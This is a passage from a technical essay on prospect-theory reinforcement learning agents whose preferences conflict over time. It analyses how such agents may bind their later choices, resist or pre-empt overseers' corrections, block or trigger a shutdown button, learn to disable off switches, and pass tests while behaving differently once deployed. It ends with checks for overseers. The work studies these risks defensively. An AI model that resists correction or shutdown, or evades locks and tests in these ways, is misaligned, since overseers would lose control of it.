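At B, Risky scores 2,430 by the agent's own criterion and Safe scores 3,000, so the test does not show that Risky is a good choice there. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) treats such conflicts as a main drawback of optimising one risk value from the start. If the CPT value represents a passenger's attitude to risk, the passenger might object at B to an action that training chose correctly. The overseer has to decide in advance whether the valuation at the start or the one at B counts.

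The plan can also become outdated if the odds change after training. Suppose Risky's chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.5. From the root, "enter, then Risky" is now worth 831, less than "enter, then Safe" (872) and the sure 950. The frozen policy still enters and plays Risky, although no valuation supports it any more. Among deterministic plans, the original remains the best until the chance of success drops below about 0.66. The agent's behaviour does not change, so the overseer cannot detect the problem by watching it and has to monitor the odds that the plan relied on.

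### Naive agents need approval step by step

An overseer who approves the naive agent's plan at the root approves a prospect worth 1,043 but gets one worth 872. The agent's reported plan is therefore good evidence of its next action but poor evidence of its later actions.

Approving each step separately helps only if the overseer ignores the agent's current plan. In the casino without a deadline, the naive gambler who is 1 down plans to leave at 2 down, but on reaching 2 down plans to leave at 3 down, and so on. An overseer who allowed each bet because the current plan stopped after the next loss would allow every bet. Step-by-step approval also needs a limit on total losses since the start of the episode, which replanning cannot reset.

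Other parties can exploit the reversals too, for example by selling the agent one plan at the root and charging it to switch at B. The agent may also gain nothing from its flexibility. Zhang constructs a problem without chance events in which the naive strategy costs a fifth more than an available alternative at every moment before the end.

### Sophisticated agents forecast well, but leave gaps in the record

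The sophisticated agent's plan is what *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) calls self-enforcing, so an overseer can approve the whole plan at once if the agent's model of its later choices is accurate. If someone fine-tunes the agent's behaviour at B without updating that model, the agent will mispredict its choice there.

Designers can aim for the sophisticated type. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) makes the equilibrium policy the target of learning. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies when such policies exist and how to compute them, for objectives that also reward randomness in the agent's choices.

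This agent is harder to test because it avoids situations where it expects to depart from the plan it now prefers. While it can take the sure 950, it never enters, so a thousand ordinary episodes don't show what it does at B. If the sure amount falls to 850, it starts entering and plays Safe.

### The argument from sophistication to self-binding

A sophisticated agent may also want to limit its own later choices. This could become a problem for oversight if four premises hold:

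1. The agent's preferences conflict over time.
2. The agent predicts the conflict.
3. It has some means of binding its later choices.
4. The binding also stops other people from changing its policy.

The first three are enough to make the agent bind itself in the small problem, where a lock on Risky raises the root value from 950 to 1,043. An agent that can choose its surroundings needs no special device. For example, the sophisticated agent of Evans and colleagues takes a detour to avoid temptation.

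The fourth premise connects self-binding to corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it meets at least these conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

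If the agent has locked in Risky, an overseer might still switch it to Safe at B. When the switch is certain, entering is worth 872, so the agent takes the 950 instead and loses 93 compared with an unbreakable lock. When the chance of a switch is even, entering is worth about 1,015, a loss of 28. The agent would therefore give up something at the root to prevent the correction, but would welcome it at B, where it prefers Safe. An overseer who asks only at B whether the agent accepts correction will miss its earlier incentive to prevent it.

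### What the work on self-modification assumes

An agent that maximises expected utility will normally achieve more of its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. This is the usual argument that agents will resist correction, and it does not assume that an agent's preferences conflict over time.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised this for agents that can rewrite themselves at any step. What happens depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

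| Agent | Whose goals judge the future? | Which policy does it expect to follow later? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Either | Replaces its goal with one that is trivially satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its modified policy | Resists modification |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that a realistic agent with an optimal initial policy makes only modifications that keep its actions optimal by its original goals. The paper adds that such an agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in those goals.

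The proof assumes discounted expected utility. An action's value is then an average over what may happen next, so making the later policy worse in one case and no better in the others must lower the action's current value. This does not hold for the CPT value, since replacing Risky with Safe improves the valuation at B but worsens the one at the root.

A prospect-theory agent can have a reason to change its criterion in order to protect its plan. At the root, a sophisticated agent that could edit itself would gain by removing the probability weighting it will use at B. It would then compare average returns there, 3,200 for Risky and 3,000 for Safe, and play Risky, so entering would be worth 1,043. It would not undo the edit at B, because that would lead to Safe, which the new criterion ranks lower. By contrast, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent judging by its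 present utility will not choose to modify its utility function or its time discounting.

*Corrigibility* also assumes expected utility, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that its results follow from that assumption alone. Soares and colleagues analyse one proposal, utility indifference, which gives the agent a bonus if someone presses the shutdown button. The bonus makes up for whatever the agent would otherwise have expected. For an expected-utility agent, expected utility then doesn't depend on the chance of a press, so the agent gains nothing by changing that chance alone.

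With probability weighting, the chance of a button press affects the value of the agent's prospect. Suppose Risky is the only option at B, and the designer pays a sure 2,430, Risky's CPT value, if someone presses the button first. The prospect is worth 2,430 if the agent knows whether the button will be pressed, but only about 2,310 if the chance of a press is even. The agent would therefore pay to remove the uncertainty, either by blocking the button or by getting it pressed.

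The proposal already has faults under expected utility. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails. The agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, which raises its calculated value from 5 to 10. They suggest a solution may require abandoning utility maximisation, but the example at B shows that switching to prospect theory alone does not help.

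These theorems also describe ideal optimisers. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider an agent whose choices can each fall short of the best by up to ε. With a discount factor γ, a harm t − 1 steps ahead is weighted by γ^(t−1), so the agent may accept a modification that later causes a loss of ε/γ^(t−1). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this worst-case loss reaches the maximum possible after about 67 steps. Their model still assumes exponential discounting, and so consistent preferences, but it shows that even a drive to preserve goals may not keep an imperfect agent stable.

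### How far does the argument go?

The closest existing analysis, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), supports part of this. It studies agents whose inconsistency comes from a changing reward function. In its example, an agent's initial reward function wrongly favours collecting rocks over diamonds, and a user corrects it if the agent walks past. An agent that plans for this change avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores it, much like a naive agent, doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

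The paper derives both results under certain assumptions, including that the reward function cannot directly affect the rest of the environment. It does not recommend one design for every purpose, since an agent that ignores changes to its reward function leaves the user free to correct it, while an agent that plans for them protects the reward function from accidents.

A policy trained by gradient ascent may store only action probabilities, with no model of its later choices and no concept of a lock. An agent that behaves like the sophisticated type therefore doesn't necessarily have a drive to bind itself. But training can reward binding even without such a model. If the lock is one of the available actions, a program that learns values state by state will learn that the lock scores 1,043 and choose it.

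*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) measured a similar effect in small environments where a supervisor could interrupt the agents. Agents trained by a search over whole-episode reward learned to disable an off switch, while agents trained by Q-learning ignored the interruptions and didn't disable it. The difference came from the learning objective and didn't require building a self-model into the agents. None of the objectives included probability weighting, so the experiment doesn't test its effect. But trajectory-level CPT training is also a search over complete policies, so it could plausibly produce agents that respond to interruptions in the same way. That would make a precommitted agent hard to interrupt even though it never reconsiders its plan.

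The overseer can also bind the agent with a lock that the overseer controls. This gives the agent the same 1,043 at the root and removes its reason to build a lock that excludes the overseer. At B, however, the agent has an incentive to escape the lock, because doing so would raise its valuation by 570. The agent therefore has to be unable to tamper with the lock. The lock should restrict only the choice between Safe and Risky, so that the overseer can still shut the agent down.

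Zhang questions whether an agent's successive decisions should be treated as moves by rival players. People in a game may distrust one another, but a single agent has no obvious reason to play against itself. If it can coordinate its decisions over time, it needs no lock. Designers can also prevent the plan and the later choice from conflicting, as Coache and Jaimungal do by training agents on nested, time-consistent risk measures. This changes the objective, and in the small problem an agent trained this way declines the lock.

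The first three premises hold by construction for an explicit sophisticated planner that has a lock available. The fourth premise is the weakest, because a lock against the agent's own reversal need not exclude the overseer. It becomes plausible mainly when the agent expects the overseer to make the change it wants to prevent.

### How engineering changes the type after testing

An agent can pass its tests as one type and enter service as another, even if nobody touches u, w or x₀. The following changes are all derived from the small problem:

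| Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Add a planner that searches afresh at every step and expects to follow its latest plan | Enters, then Safe (naive) |
| Restart at B, without its history, an agent that plans once per episode | Plays Safe after having entered for Risky |
| Fine-tune only on episodes that start at B, leaving the root policy fixed | Enters, then Safe, if the updates move the policy away from Risky |
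| Fine-tune at B, then update the root using the new behaviour at B | Takes the 950 (as a sophisticated agent would) |
| Cut episodes off at B and count its CPT value as a certain reward | Takes the 950 (as a nested agent would) |

Added search may be hard to notice. If the planner runs only when the policy seems uncertain, it could keep the first decision the same and change the action at B, which the agent reaches in a quarter of its episodes. The agent would then still pass tests that mostly record the first decision.

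Cutting up episodes to save computing time changes the objective the agent is trained on. Starting late removes the chance events that made Risky the better plan, and stopping early replaces a spread of returns with one number. The designer may still describe both as practice on part of the same task.

An interruption can change an agent's behaviour even when its policy is frozen. In Lepel and Barakat's two-step task, the best policy gambles 40% of the time after a first reward of 1 and never otherwise. If a pause between the steps always resets the recorded total to 0, this policy never gambles, and its CPT value falls from 0.625 to about 0.566, below the 0.616 that a policy without memory can reach. In the small problem, the same reset would not harm a frozen policy, because the total at B is already 0.

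### Practical checks

Before deployment, the overseer should record how often training episodes began in each state, and whether the designer pooled the returns or averaged separate CPT values. Both can determine the agent's action at B. The overseer should also record the starting states expected in deployment, since test results from other starting states may not apply.

Whenever the agent pauses, the system should save everything its policy observes. For a reward-augmented policy, that means the state, the time step and the accumulated reward. Some designs may also need a CVaR threshold, the result of a random draw or a record of missed branches. A simple test for lost memory is to compare paused and unpaused runs. In the two-step task, an intact policy that has already earned 1 has only about a 1% chance of declining to gamble nine times in a row, so nine refusals after a pause would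 suggest that memory was lost.

The overseer should retest the agent after any change to how it plans or learns, including how often it replans and how far ahead it looks. The test should compare an agent that starts at B with one that reaches B through the draw. If the results suggest a naive replanner, the overseer should switch to approving individual steps, with a fixed overall limit. If they suggest a sophisticated planner, the overseer should control any locks and prevent the agent from editing its own planner or weighting function.

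These checks are derived from theory, and nobody seems to have measured how well they work on CPT agents. Measurements do support one further check, testing whether training has taught the agent to avoid interruptions. Discarding interrupted episodes from the training data is not a safe remedy, because a search over whole episodes would then favour policies that get themselves interrupted when things go badly, since their worst returns would never count. The same incentive led Soares and colleagues' agent to build an arm that presses its own button.
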